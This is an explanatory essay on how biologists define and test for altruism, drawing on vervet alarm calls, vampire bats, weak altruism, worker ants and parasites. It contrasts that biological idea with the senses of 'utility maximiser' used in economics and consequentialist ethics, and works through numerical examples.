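# Biological altruism and utility maximisation: how evolved helping differs from maximising the good

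## What altruism and maximisation mean

Biological altruism is behaviour that raises the reproductive success of other organisms and lowers the actor's own. The alarm call of the vervet, a small African monkey that lives in groups, is a standard example. A vervet that sees a leopard barks, which sends the other monkeys running for the trees but draws the leopard's attention to the caller. In economics and decision theory, an agent maximises utility when it ranks the possible outcomes and picks the act that it expects to turn out best. Both ideas can describe a creature that does good to others, but altruism concerns the effects of behaviour on reproduction and utility maximisation concerns how an agent chooses, so a creature can fit one description without fitting the other.

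### Three questions about one call

The alarm call's benefit to its hearers is well established. In *Monkey responses to three different alarm calls* (1980), Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler reported playing recorded alarms to vervets when no predator was about. The sound alone was enough to prompt the right response. The monkeys ran into trees for the leopard alarm, looked up for the eagle alarm and looked down for the snake alarm.

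A biologist who asks whether the call is altruistic is asking about fitness, which means the number of offspring an organism can expect over its lifetime. "Expected" here means averaged over luck, so a monkey that lightning kills in its first year did not have low fitness on that account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* makes the consequences for fitness the whole test and leaves intentions out of it. By that test the sterile workers in an ant colony are altruists of the most extreme kind, since they leave no offspring and spend their lives helping the queen to reproduce, though presumably no ant intends anything. (A looser definition, weak altruism, lets the actor gain too, so long as those it helps gain more.)

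In ordinary speech, altruism depends on motive, so the monkey's call is altruistic if it called because it wanted the others to be safe. Philosophers use the term psychological altruism for acting from a desire for another's good, for that other's sake. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* points out, that good can be of any kind, whereas biological altruism counts only effects on reproduction. The ants are altruistic in the biological sense but not the psychological one. A mother who nurses her sick child out of love is an example of the reverse. Her motive is altruistic, but biologists do not count her care as altruism because helping her own offspring raises her own fitness. This does not imply that she is secretly selfish, or that the ants are, since selfishness in the everyday sense also requires a motive.

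A consequentialist asks instead whether the monkey could have done anything better. Maximising consequentialism is the moral view that the right act is the one with the best consequences overall, no matter who benefits. The consequentialist's answer can differ from the biologist's, as an invented example shows. Suppose that calling at once adds 2 percentage points to the caller's own risk of death and takes 1 point off the risk of each of eight companions, for a net gain of 8 − 2 = 6 points. Suppose also that the monkey could climb a tree first and call from there at no extra risk to itself, but that the delay would cut the benefit to 0.9 points for each companion. The net gain would then be 8 × 0.9 = 7.2 points. If survival is all that matters, the consequentialist prefers the later call, but the biologist finds altruism only in the earlier one, because the later call adds nothing to the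 caller's risk.

### Why the call evolved

Natural selection requires that organisms reproduce, that their offspring inherit their design, that designs vary, and that differences in design cause differences in the rate of reproduction (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990, *The Past Explains the Present*). Designs that reproduce faster become more common. An adaptation is a trait that evolved this way because of its effects. The eye, for example, evolved because it let animals see.

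Other things being equal, vervets that keep quiet should leave more offspring than those that give alarm calls, because they hear the warnings without drawing leopards by calling. Silence should therefore spread. One possible reason calling persists is that the hearers tend to carry the caller's genes. Hamilton's rule gives the condition under which help to relatives can spread despite its cost, and vervet groups contain many relatives because related females stay together with their young.

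Alternatively, calling may harm the caller less than the textbook story assumes, or not at all. *Vervet monkey (Chlorocebus pygerythrus) alarm calls to leopards* (Isbell and Bidner, 2016) reports on 14 months of tracking vervets and leopards in Laikipia, Kenya, with satellite collars, sound recorders and camera traps, which were used to minimise disturbance by human observers. Two collared leopards came near the vervets' sleeping trees on eight nights when the recorder was working, and the vervets called on four of those nights. On three of the four, the leopard was within 200 metres when the calling began. Each time it changed direction, and it was at least 200 metres away by the next usable position fix, 14 to 26 minutes after the first call. On the fourth night, the vervets did not call until they had already moved more than 200 metres from the leopard, which stayed where it was. On the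 four nights without calls, the leopards carried on along the river.

Leopards hunt by ambush, and a leopard that has lost the advantage of surprise has little reason to stay. If that is what happened, the call protects the caller along with everyone else. Biologists often call this mutual benefit, and it evolves far more easily than altruism because a monkey that kept quiet would be worse off. *Social environment predicts alarm calling in Eurasian magpies* lists other routes to mutual benefit, including calls that bring companions to mob the predator and calls that confuse it by making everyone flee at once. Three nights are not many, but the wider record is consistent with them. Over the 15 hours from late afternoon to morning, the cameras caught the fewest leopards in the hours with the most alarm calls. Isbell and Bidner tracked where leopards went, but they did not measure whether callers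 lived longer or bred more than silent monkeys, which is what determines whether the call is altruistic in the biological sense. Calling it altruistic therefore assumes that it attracts more danger than it drives off, which may be false.

### How the call works

Suppose selection favoured callers because calling helped their relatives survive. That would explain why calling evolved, but not what a vervet feels or wants when it calls. The monkey might want to save its sister, or it might bark because it is frightened and has company. Either mechanism could save the sister, and selection could have favoured either. Tooby and Cosmides think people confuse the two levels of explanation because evolution, in which successful designs accumulate, looks a little like an animal pursuing a goal. People can then easily attribute evolution's supposed "goal" to the animal.

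Evidence about the mechanism has to come from observing what makes animals start and stop calling. Cheney and Seyfarth (1996) reviewed the evidence available at the time in *Function and Intention in the Calls of Non-Human Primates*. Vervets often stay silent when alone, so they take account of whether others can hear them, but they seem not to take account of what those others know. They keep calling long after the whole group has seen a leopard and reached safety. Infant vervets give the eagle alarm at pigeons, and adults never correct them. In experiments with captive macaques, mothers who could see a danger did not call more when their offspring were unaware of it than when their offspring could see it too.

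Baboons are a clearer case in the same paper. They bark loudly when they move through woodland, and the barks let a lost animal find the group. Because the barks come in clusters, they sound like question and answer. Cheney and Seyfarth's team played females the bark of a mother, daughter or sister in 36 trials. The females barked back in 19% of them, mostly when they were at the rear of the group or had no other female within 25 metres. Females safe in the middle of the group, who were best placed to guide a lost relative, usually stayed silent. The barks help lost baboons, but the barker's own risk of getting lost seems to trigger them.

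In *Sex differences in the acoustic structure of terrestrial alarm calls*, Dubreuil, Notman and colleagues (2024) also suggest that vervet alarm calls go with the caller's emotional state in threatening situations generally. They cite earlier recordings in which males fighting other males give barks much like their leopard alarms.

Vervets that keep calling after everyone is safe seem mindless if the calls serve only to inform, but less so if they keep the leopard moving. Isbell and Bidner treat this habit as a hint that the calls deter predators. In contrast, *An Audience Effect in Sooty Mangabey Alarm Calling* reports that sooty mangabeys, West African monkeys, adjusted their calling when experimenters put out model vipers in the Taï forest of Ivory Coast. They called more when fewer others were nearby, and less when they had already heard an alarm. The experiment doesn't show whether the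 mangabeys recognised that others already knew about the snake or were simply less startled by it after a warning.

It is also unclear whether young vervets adjust their calls to their relatives. In *Juvenile vervet monkeys rely on others when responding to danger*, Mohr, van de Waal and colleagues (2023) showed unfamiliar model raptors to 15 juveniles. The juveniles stayed silent in 10 of 11 trials with their mother nearby, 12 of 15 with unrelated monkeys and 6 of 14 with siblings. Despite these differences, the statistical model found no effect of company, and the sample was too small to settle the question.

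### Four senses of "utility maximiser"

The phrase "utility maximiser" has at least four meanings, so people who disagree about whether a vervet that gives an alarm call is one may be making different claims.

Biologists who say that an animal maximises something usually mean its own fitness. Slides by the behavioural ecologist Alex Kacelnik, hosted by the Cogito Foundation, define rationality in the biological sense as an individual's maximisation of its own genes' future frequency. Kacelnik adds that fitness, unlike utility in economics, is defined in advance. Biologists therefore don't need to observe a monkey's choices to find out what counts as success for it. But whether an animal is maximising its fitness depends on how fitness is measured. If calling leaves a vervet with fewer offspring on balance, the caller is not maximising its number of offspring, but it may still be maximising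 its inclusive fitness. Inclusive fitness is the animal's own fitness without others' help plus its effects on the fitness of others, weighted by relatedness. This measure is closer to Kacelnik's definition.

Economists have a more permissive idea. A utility function is a numerical ranking of outcomes, and in their sense an agent maximises utility if its choices fit some fixed function of this kind. *The roots of rationality* states the point in general form: any choices that satisfy the standard axioms of consistency can be represented as maximising a stable preference ordering, whatever process lies behind them. Consider a vervet that, on seeing a leopard, would rather call than flee in silence, and would rather flee in silence than freeze. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 describe it perfectly well. If the same monkey would also rather freeze than call, no numbers will do, because they would have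 to satisfy

u(call) > u(flee) > u(freeze) > u(call),

which would make u(call) greater than itself. The test says nothing about what the monkey values. One that always calls in company passes, and so does one that never calls at all. Nor does it require any arithmetic in the monkey's head. Behaviour that matches the maximising of some function, with or without calculation, is as-if maximisation.

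This test is so permissive that its result depends on what the observer allows into the ranking. Kacelnik's slides describe a game, played for real money, in which the usual economic prediction is that people will not trust their partner. More than half trusted a partner whose photograph had a neutral expression, and close to 70% trusted one who smiled. Kacelnik counts this as evidence against economic rationality. It is evidence against the view that people care only about their own winnings and expect the same of others, but a player who also cares about the partner's winnings, or who takes a smile as a sign of honesty, can trust and still be consistent. If the observer may rewrite the ranking after each choice, every creature passes, and the claim that a creature maximises utility has no content.

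Maximising can also mean a process that an agent actually carries out, in which it represents its options, predicts what would follow from each, and compares the results. A chess program that searches through possible moves and scores the positions they lead to is a maximiser in this sense. Cheney and Seyfarth's observations are evidence that monkeys do not reason about what others know, which makes it unlikely that a caller works out how much its companions will learn from the call. But a monkey without that ability could still compare outcomes in some simpler way, for instance by how close each companion is to a tree.

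Moral philosophers, finally, may have in mind an agent that maximises everyone's welfare. The vervet falls short of this standard even if its call is as dangerous to the caller and as useful to others as the textbooks say. The call helps the monkeys within earshot, but the leopard then goes hungry or kills a bushbuck instead, and the welfare of both those animals would have to be counted too. Nothing in the work on vervets suggests that the call depends on weighing the welfare of every animal affected.

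An animal's behaviour can fit one of these meanings without fitting the others. A vervet might correctly calculate that silence would leave it with the most descendants, and keep quiet while its companions died. It would be maximising its own fitness, and it could be perfectly consistent, but it would not be maximising the general welfare. Another vervet might calculate nothing and bark in fright at any leopard-shaped thing whenever it has company. If its companions are mostly kin and most leopard-shaped things are leopards, it may still do about as well by inclusive fitness as a monkey that calculated.

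Tooby and Cosmides wrote in a 1992 chapter, quoted in the Alignment Forum's entry *Adaptation Executors*, that organisms are "best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". On this view, organisms run mechanisms that past selection shaped, and do not themselves aim at fitness. This claim is about how organisms work, and leaves open whether they behave as if they were maximising something.

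## How biologists decide that an act is altruistic

Biologists could have a complete record of which vervet monkeys gave alarm calls and how many offspring each monkey left, and still be unable to say whether calling was altruistic. They would first have to decide what counts as a loss to the caller, what to measure that loss against, how long to keep counting, which animals to compare the caller with, and whose act the call was. Depending on these choices, the same helping behaviour can be classed as altruism, self-interest or exploitation.

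### Counting in offspring

Many economists and other social scientists call an act altruistic if it costs the actor something and benefits somebody else. *Behavioral Altruism is an Unhelpful Scientific Category* (McCullough, 2019) links this usage to the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer and distinguishes it from the evolutionary concept. For social scientists the cost can be money, food, time or risk, but evolutionary biologists count offspring. If a monkey gives away fruit it was too full to eat, and raises as many young as it would have anyway, it has lost the fruit but its fitness is unchanged.

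The usual classification goes back to William Hamilton, the biologist behind Hamilton's rule. West, Griffin and Gardner (2007), in *Social semantics*, set it out like this:

| | Recipient gains | Recipient loses |
|---|---|---|
| Actor gains | Mutual benefit | Selfishness |
| Actor loses | Altruism | Spite |

Biologists count these gains and losses in direct fitness, meaning the animal's own offspring and not those of its relatives. If they used inclusive fitness instead, evolved altruism would no longer count as altruism, because help to relatives spreads when it raises the helper's inclusive fitness, which is a gain for the helper on that measure. The biologist Robert Trivers defined altruism by inclusive fitness in 1971, but West and colleagues object that selection could not favour such behaviour unless the loss were only short-term.

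Biologists measure the loss against the number of offspring the actor would have had if it had not acted. A vervet that gives alarm calls all its life and leaves six offspring is an altruist if it would have left seven by staying silent, but not if it would have left five. Biologists can't observe how many it would have left, so they have to estimate the number from other monkeys, and the quiet ones may also differ from the callers in age, rank or health.

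Definitions differ on whether an act is altruistic if it helps another individual but has no effect on the actor. Foster (2008), in *Altruism*, uses a version of Hamilton's table in which an altruistic act can have a negative or zero effect on the actor, whereas West and colleagues require a loss.

### Favours that come back

Vampire bats die if they go without food for more than a couple of days, and on any given night some fail to feed. Others in the group regurgitate blood for them. This looks altruistic if we count only that night, when the donor loses a meal and the hungry bat gains one, but the donor may be the hungry one next week. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gerald Wilkinson and his colleagues found that bats tended to share with close associates and were more likely to feed those that had recently fed them.

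A donor can gain from giving if it makes the donor more likely to receive help later. In an invented example, giving a meal lowers the donor's expected lifetime offspring by 0.02, and receiving one when starving raises it by 0.1. If giving tonight makes the donor 50 percentage points more likely to get such a meal later, the expected return is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, a net gain of 0.03. Measured over a lifetime, the gift is altruistic only if it raises the chance of a return by less than 0.02 / 0.1, or 20 percentage points.

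Trivers proposed in 1971 that help between unrelated animals could evolve if the help is later returned, and called this reciprocal altruism. The animals have to meet repeatedly, recognise each other and stop helping those that do not help back. They need not belong to the same species. On coral reefs, small cleaner fish remove parasites from the mouths of large fish. A large fish that is attacked with a cleaner in its mouth sometimes waits for the cleaner to leave before it flees, although it could swallow the cleaner and flee at once. Trivers argued that large fish benefit from keeping a cleaner alive because they return to the same one many times.

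The encyclopedia illustrates the logic with a game called the prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 11 units of fitness if both help and 5 if both refuse. If only one helps, the helper gets nothing and the refuser gets 20. In a single meeting, refusing always yields more, since 20 is more than 11 and 5 is more than 0. If the players meet ten times, however, one can play tit-for-tat, which means helping at the first meeting and then copying the partner's previous move. Two tit-for-tat players get 11 × 10 = 110 units each. A player that always refuses gets 20 from its first meeting with a tit-for-tat player and 5 from each of the other nine, for a total of 65, which is more than its partner's 45 but well short of 110.

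Most reciprocal altruism therefore benefits the helper after a delay, and West and colleagues classify it as mutual benefit. Hamilton also thought "reciprocal altruism" was a misnomer. Exchanges between relatives are harder to classify because some of the benefit may come through kin.

Biologists count an act's effects over a lifetime because helping that leaves the helper better off overall can spread among strangers, while helping that does not can spread only if it tends to reach other carriers of the same genes. Lifetime fitness is very hard to measure, however. A biologist who watches one bat feed another can see the donor's loss at once, but may need years to find out whether the donor recovers it. Clear examples of reciprocity outside humans are also rather few, so biologists should not simply assume that an unexplained favour between unrelated animals is reciprocal.

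### Gaining less than one's partner

The acts described so far are strongly altruistic because the actor's loss is absolute. Weak altruism, a concept the biologist David Sloan Wilson introduced in the 1970s, requires only that the actor lose relative to those it helps. In the encyclopedia's example, an act gives the actor 10 extra offspring and its partner 20.

Suppose animals meet in pairs, and some perform this act while others do not. When both animals in a pair perform it, each gets 10 from its own act and 20 from its partner's. In each cell below, the first number is the payoff to the animal on the left.

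| | Partner performs the act | Partner does not |
|---|---|---|
| Performs the act | 30, 30 | 10, 20 |
| Does not | 20, 10 | 0, 0 |

Performing pays 10 more than not performing, whatever the partner does. If pairs form at random and a fraction p of the population performs the act, then the average payoffs are

performers: 30p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 20p

non-performers: 20p + 0(1 − p) = 20p.

The difference is 10 at every value of p, so the act spreads whether it is rare or common, even if partners are unrelated. But in every mixed pair, the performer gets 10 and its partner gets 20.

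Weak altruism arises easily when the actor shares in the good it produces. *Genetic hitchhiking can promote the initial spread of strong altruism* separates "other-only" traits, which benefit everyone in the group except the actor, from "whole-group" traits, which benefit the actor too. Other-only traits are always strongly altruistic, but whole-group traits can be weakly or strongly altruistic, as an example from West and colleagues shows. An animal uses x to produce something worth 3x to its pair, and the two share it equally. Each gets 1.5x, so the actor gains 0.5x overall. If the product were worth only 1.5x, each would get 0.75x and the actor would lose 0.25x overall. The act would then be strongly altruistic, even though the behaviour might look exactly the same to an observer.

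West and colleagues would drop the term weak altruism because it can cover acts that evolve purely through the benefit to the actor. Wilson replies that weak altruism still needs selection between groups, with each pair counting as a small group. Suppose 100 pairs are drawn at random from a population in which half the animals perform the act, and each animal's payoff is its total number of offspring. On average, 25 pairs contain two performers, 50 contain one and 25 contain none.

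| Pairs | Performers' offspring | Non-performers' offspring |
|---|---|---|
| 25 with two performers | 1,500 | 0 |
| 50 mixed | 500 | 1,000 |
| 25 with none | 0 | 0 |
| All 100 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

The performers' share drops from a half to a third within the mixed pairs, but rises from a half to two thirds across the whole population, because pairs with more performers have more offspring. On Wilson's view, selection within groups works against the act, but selection between groups makes it spread. Wilson (2017), in *Reaching a New Plateau for the Acceptance of Multilevel Selection*, still argues that behaviour that serves the group must evolve by selection between groups if selection within them does not favour it.

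Wilson compares animals in the same pair, while his opponents compare animals that have the same partner. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith (2002), in *Individualist and Multi-level Perspectives on Selection in Structured Populations*, proved that the two ways of counting offspring are mathematically equivalent. One assigns offspring to each individual according to who else is in its group. The other assigns a total to each group and then divides it among the members. Anyone who has one set of figures can calculate the other, and both give two thirds in the example, so no count of offspring could show that one side is right. Wilson and the philosopher Elliott Sober held that only the group description captures the causes. But whichever description is better, a performer that stopped performing would have 10 fewer offspring, so it is hard to see what it sacrifices by continuing.

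The choice of comparison group has also caused problems in research on human cooperation. In Herbert Gintis's 2000 model, "strong reciprocators" cooperate and punish those who don't. He called them altruistic because they help unrelated people to their own disadvantage. West and colleagues point out that this disadvantage is relative to the rest of the group, and that someone who does worse than other members may still do better than people in other groups.

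Suppose each member of a group of four starts with 1 unit of resources. One member puts its unit into a common pool, where it doubles, and the four share the result equally. The contributor ends up with 0.5 and the others with 1.5 each, 5 units in all. In a second group nobody contributes, and the four members keep 1 unit each. The groups compete, and the poorer one reproduces only 30% as successfully as the richer one. West and colleagues measure fitness as a member's share of its group's resources times the group's success. That gives the contributor (0.5 / 5) × 1 = 0.1, and a member of the idle group (1 / 4) × 0.3 = 0.075. The contributor is the poorest individual in either group, but it has higher fitness than the members of the idle group. Doing worse than one's companions is therefore poor evidence of a sacrifice. This does not prove that people in Gintis's model cooperate for their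 own advantage, since the simulations leave unclear how much of the benefit is direct.

Widening the comparison to the whole population can also reveal individuals that the act harms. *How to distinguish altruism from spite* (2013), which follows an act's lifetime effects on everyone, notes that where the population's total fitness is limited, gains for some individuals must mean losses for others. If nest sites are scarce, for example, and a performer and its partner raise 30 extra young, those young take places from the young of other animals, so the act helps the partner but harms the neighbours.

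### Three definitions in one notation

In *What is altruism?*, Kerr, Godfrey-Smith and Feldman (2004) trace the disagreements over altruism to the questions of who receives the benefit and how to assess the cost. The notation in Kerr and Godfrey-Smith's earlier paper makes the differences exact. In a group of n animals, of which i are altruists, α(i) is the expected number of offspring of each altruist and β(i) is that of each non-altruist.

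Sober and Wilson's definition requires that altruists do worse than their companions in every mixed group, and that the group as a whole does better the more altruists it contains:

α(i) < β(i), and iα(i) + (n − i)β(i) rises with i.

Marcy Uyenoyama and Marcus Feldman used the same cost but a different benefit. In their version every animal, of either type, does better when its group contains one more altruist:

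α(i) < β(i), α(i + 1) > α(i), and β(i + 1) > β(i).

Strong altruism, put in the same terms, needs a different cost. Consider an animal with i altruists among its companions. If it helps, the group contains i + 1 altruists and it has α(i + 1) offspring. If it doesn't help, it has β(i). So the condition is

α(i + 1) < β(i),

together with a gain for the companions. Here the animal's fitness as a helper is compared with its own fitness as a non-helper in the same company, and not with anybody else's.

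Three cases, each with a group of two, show how the verdicts differ. The first is the act that gives the actor 10 offspring and its partner 20. The second is a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. In the third, an invented case, each animal would have 5 offspring if left alone, and a helper gives up 4 so that its partner can have 1 more.

| Case | Sober and Wilson | Uyenoyama and Feldman | Strong altruism |
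|---|---|---|---|
| Actor gains 10, partner gains 20 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Helping in one round of the prisoner's dilemma | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Actor loses 4, partner gains 1 | No | Yes | Yes |

The wasteful helper fails Sober and Wilson's condition because the pair's total falls from 10 to 7 when one helps and to 4 when both do. It is still a strong altruist, since Hamilton's classification requires only that the actor loses and the recipient gains. Strong altruism can therefore leave a group with fewer offspring than selfishness would.

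### Do others have to end up ahead?

An altruist can end up better off than the individual it helps, and an animal can end up worse off than others without helping anyone. The common description of an altruist as acting so that others' outcomes exceed its own is therefore wrong if "outcomes" means where everyone ends up. Suppose someone with 100 units gives 10 to someone with 5. The giver loses 10 units by helping but still has 90, while the recipient has 15. Now suppose two animals have 50 units each, and one injures itself and loses 20 without helping the other. The injured animal ends up with 30 units, while the other still has 50.

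The gloss works better if it compares gains, so that an altruist is an actor whose act benefits others more than it benefits the actor. The rich giver, who loses 10 while the recipient gains 10, then qualifies, and so does the animal that gains 10 while its partner gains 20. But the animal that injures itself also qualifies, because it loses 20 while others are unaffected. The gloss therefore needs another condition, that others gain something.

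With that condition it comes close to weak altruism, though the two can differ when the animals start with unequal numbers of offspring. Suppose an animal with 5 offspring gains 10 while a partner with 100 gains 20. The first gains less, but its share of their combined offspring rises from 5 in 105 (about 5%) to 15 in 135 (about 11%). Its fitness relative to its partner's has risen, so on that measure the act is not even weakly altruistic. This difference doesn't arise in the 10 and 20 example, where both animals start level. Neither reading of the gloss captures strong altruism, which depends on whether the actor loses by helping, not on whether anyone overtakes it.

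### Whose act is it?

McCullough thinks the evolutionary concept of altruism avoids the conceptual problems he finds in the social scientists' version. Halperin and Levy, in *What, If Anything, is Biological Altruism?*, give reasons to doubt this. Whenever one organism gains fitness and another loses it, the loser may have helped the winner, or the winner may have exploited the loser. The fitness changes are the same either way. To tell the two cases apart, biologists must first decide which organism acted, and Halperin and Levy argue that they have no principled way to do so.

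For an act to count as altruistic, its benefit to others must be connected with the reason the behaviour exists. A deer that falls into a pit may feed a wolf, but nobody would call the deer an altruist. Requiring that the benefit be regular would exclude such accidents, but it would not exclude turtle hatchlings, most of which are regularly eaten by gulls and herons as they cross a beach to the sea. West and colleagues apply a similar requirement to cooperation. Elephant dung feeds dung beetles, but they do not call this cooperation because the beetles' benefit is no part of the reason elephants produce dung.

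The philosopher Jonathan Birch built this connection into a definition of altruism in 2017. In the simple form that Halperin and Levy discuss, a behaviour is altruistic if selection has maintained it in recent history because it raises the reproductive success of others, even though it lowers the actor's own. The deer that falls into a pit and feeds wolves is not an altruist, because selection has not maintained falling into pits for its benefit to wolves. Worker ants that build a nest are altruists even if a storm washes the nest away before the queen can benefit, because nest building has usually helped in the past.

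Parasites are a harder case. The oak bush-cricket cannot swim and normally hops away from ponds. When it carries a parasitic hairworm, it jumps in and drowns, and the worm emerges into the water, where it breeds. The jump harms the bush-cricket, benefits the worm, and evolved because of that benefit. Halperin and Levy conclude that Birch's definition makes the bush-cricket an altruist. One reply is that parasites hijack behaviour that evolved because it was useful to the host. This works for warblers that feed a cuckoo chick, since they evolved to feed the chicks in their nests, but not for bush-crickets, which don't jump into ponds when uninfected.

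Halperin and Levy support their conclusion by asking why katydids have not evolved a defence. The usual answer is that a defence would do the host more harm than good, and they infer that selection has maintained the host's behaviour. That may be so, but it does not follow that selection has maintained it because the worm benefits. If the usual answer is right, katydids remain vulnerable because a defence would leave them worse off. The worm's success explains why worms keep making katydids jump, but it does not explain why katydids remain vulnerable. Birch's definition can therefore exclude the katydid only if biologists may treat the jump as the worm's doing, which is the point in dispute.

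The same difficulty arises with the sterile worker ant, the standard example of an altruist. In some species, workers have functioning ovaries, but chemical signals from the queen or other workers keep them from breeding. In others, temperature or food during early development stops the ovaries from forming. In still others, workers lay eggs and their nestmates destroy them. Halperin and Levy see little evidence here that the worker controls its own sterility. If the queen is the actor, the act is selfish, because she gains and the worker loses.

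Birch suggested that an organism controls a trait if fine differences in the organism's state would make fine differences to the trait. Halperin and Levy reply that queens and workers have evolved together, so both probably have that kind of influence, although they know of no direct measurements.

Inclusive fitness cannot settle whether an act is altruistic, because calculating it involves assigning each effect on offspring to the individual that caused it. Statistics alone cannot settle this either. Halperin and Levy imagine a gene whose carriers have fewer offspring than other animals but whose partners have more, and which spreads from three eighths of the population to half. The carriers might share their food, most generously with one another. Alternatively, all the animals might try to steal food, with the carriers being good at stealing but bad at guarding what they have. The figures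 would be the same in both cases, but the carriers give something away only in the first.

A more promising test is to ask why a mutation that made its carrier resist would fail to spread. In katydids it might fail because the defence does its carrier more harm than good. A mutation that made worker ants lay eggs might fail because egg-laying takes food and care from the queen's brood, who are the worker's relatives and often carry the same gene. Sterility would then persist because it helps others, which meets Birch's definition. But the mutation might also fail because nestmates eat the eggs, in which case the colony is enforcing sterility on the worker. Both may happen in one nest, and worker sterility could be altruistic in some species and largely coerced in others.

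Halperin and Levy doubt that anyone will find a general criterion for identifying the actor. As alternatives, they suggest giving up the category of altruism or keeping it as a useful way of looking at some interactions. Their argument is strongest where two organisms jointly produce a trait, as queens and workers do, and weaker where one animal's behaviour is plainly its own, as when a vervet barks at a leopard and the others run.

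## How a maximising agent chooses, and where its choices part from altruism

Biologists classify an act as altruistic by comparing it only with doing nothing. A maximising agent compares all the acts open to it and performs the one it expects to turn out best. An agent that counts everybody's welfare equally will therefore refuse some acts that biologists call altruistic and perform some that they call selfish.

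### From options to a choice

The agent lists its possible acts, predicts what each could lead to and how likely each outcome is, scores the outcomes with a utility function, and picks the act with the highest average score. Likely outcomes count for more in the average than unlikely ones. If an act a leads to an outcome x with probability p(x | a), and u(x) is that outcome's score, the expected utility of the act is

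EU(a) = Σ p(x | a) × u(x),

where Σ means adding up over all the possible outcomes. The slogan for this rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* is "choose the act with the highest expected utility".

Suppose a woman could spend Saturday mending her neighbour's roof before a storm that has a 60% chance of arriving. The work would reduce her welfare by 2 units. It would save the neighbour 10 units if the storm comes and nothing otherwise. If both people's welfare counts equally, mending the roof scores 10 − 2 = 8 in a storm and −2 otherwise, compared with staying at home. Its expected utility is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × (−2) = 4, so she should mend the roof unless something else scores higher. Even if the storm never arrives, she will have chosen well given what she knew.

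The rule leaves open what the scores measure. Clavien and Chapuisat (2016), in *The evolution of utility functions and psychological altruism*, review functions that economists have proposed for dealings between two people. Writing s for the agent's own welfare and o for the other person's, three of the simplest are

egoist: u = s

partial altruist: u = s + w × o, with w between 0 and 1

impartial consequentialist: u = s + o.

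The weight w is how much the agent values a unit of the other's welfare compared with a unit of its own. It is 0 for the egoist and 1 for the impartial agent, and a negative weight would describe spite. With more than two people, the impartial agent adds up everyone's welfare.

### Four acts and three agents

The table below lists four invented acts and how each changes the agent's welfare and the other's. We assume that each unit of welfare comes with one unit of expected offspring, so that both biologists and consequentialists can use the same figures. The last three columns show each act's score for an egoist, for a partial altruist who gives the other's welfare a weight of one half, and for an impartial agent.

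| Act | Self, other | In biological terms | Egoist | Weight of one half | Impartial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2, +6 | Strong altruism | −2 | 1 | 4 |
| B | −6, +4 | Strong altruism | −6 | −4 | −2 |
| C | +10, +20 | Mutual benefit (or weak altruism) | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| D | +8, −3 | Selfishness | 8 | 6.5 | 5 |
| Nothing | 0, 0 | | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If all five options are open, all three agents choose C, and an onlooker learns nothing about how much any of them values the other's welfare. If C is not available, all three choose D, which harms the other person. The impartial agent prefers D to A by 5 to 4, because its own gain of 8 counts for as much as a gain of 8 to anybody else. A partial altruist would need a weight above 1 to choose differently. It prefers A to D only if

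−2 + 6w > 8 − 3w,

which means that w must be more than 10/9. An agent that chooses A over D therefore values the other person's welfare above its own.

The agents disagree only when neither C nor D is available. The egoist then does nothing, while the other two perform A. None of them performs B, although it is as clear a case of strong altruism as A. The impartial agent refuses B because it would lose 6 units and others would gain only 4, which is worse than doing nothing. An agent would prefer B to doing nothing only if it gave others' units more than 1.5 times the weight of its own.

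The impartial agent uses the same utility function throughout, yet it acts selfishly when D is available and altruistically when A is its best option. Maximising is a way of choosing among the available acts, whereas calling an act altruistic compares it with a baseline, and the label can change with the baseline. Compared with doing nothing, A leaves the agent 2 worse off and the other 6 better off. Compared with C, it leaves the agent 12 worse off and the other 14 worse off, which would make it spite in Hamilton's classification. The maximiser does not need a baseline, because changing the baseline adds the same number to every score and leaves the ranking unchanged.

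More elaborate functions can make helping depend on the partner or on who is ahead. In a function that the economist David Levine proposed in 1998, the weight on the other's welfare is

w = (own altruism + λ × partner's altruism) / (1 + λ),

where λ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the agent responds to its partner's character. Take an agent whose own altruism is 0.4 and whose λ is 1. With a partner whose altruism is 0.8, its weight is 0.6, and it will choose A over doing nothing. With an egoist, its weight is 0.2, and it will not, because A is worth doing only if w is more than a third.

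Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's 1999 function instead subtracts utility for inequality, whichever person is ahead. If the two people start level, C leaves the agent 10 units behind its partner. Suppose the agent loses 1.2 units of utility for each unit it is behind. C then scores 10 − 12 = −2, so the agent does nothing, even though C would benefit both of them.

### What impartiality adds

Moral philosophers who defend maximising consequentialism use the impartial function as a standard of right and wrong, and extend it to everyone an act affects. It then becomes wrong to choose B over doing nothing, though most people would disagree. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives*, Thomas Hurka notes that common-sense morality lets you give nine units of good to somebody else when you could have had ten yourself. On the impartial view you must take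 the ten, because your welfare counts the same as anyone else's.

For a maximising agent, sacrifice has no value in itself. An act that lowers your utility by 2 and raises another person's by 6 is as good as one that raises both by 2, since each act adds 4 to the total. If you could raise the other person's utility by 6 without lowering your own, you would have to do that instead.

When a sacrifice does produce the most good, however, the view requires it no matter how large it is. In Hurka's examples, spending an evening watching television is wrong if you could do more good volunteering at a food bank, and volunteering there is wrong if you could do still more good delivering medical aid in Africa. The view also requires you to keep giving to people who are worse off for as long as they gain more than you lose, possibly until you are as badly off as they are. If your death would save two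 strangers, it requires you to die. No act is therefore admirable to do but not wrong to omit.

Some consequentialists reply that the view requires less of people in practice, because they know far better how to help themselves and their families than how to help distant strangers. Hurka grants this some force, but a well-off person hardly needs special knowledge to see that $1,000 would do more for people facing starvation than for his own family. Other consequentialists accept that the view requires a great deal and deny that this counts against it. The philosopher Peter Singer imagines a child drowning in a pond, whom you could save by getting your clothes dirty. Nearly everyone thinks you must save the child, and Singer argues that giving to famine relief does not differ in any way that matters. But the case supports a duty to make modest sacrifices for large benefits, and Singer recognises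 that it does not establish a duty to maximise. To support that duty, he would need a case in which everyone agreed that you must give up your legs or your life.

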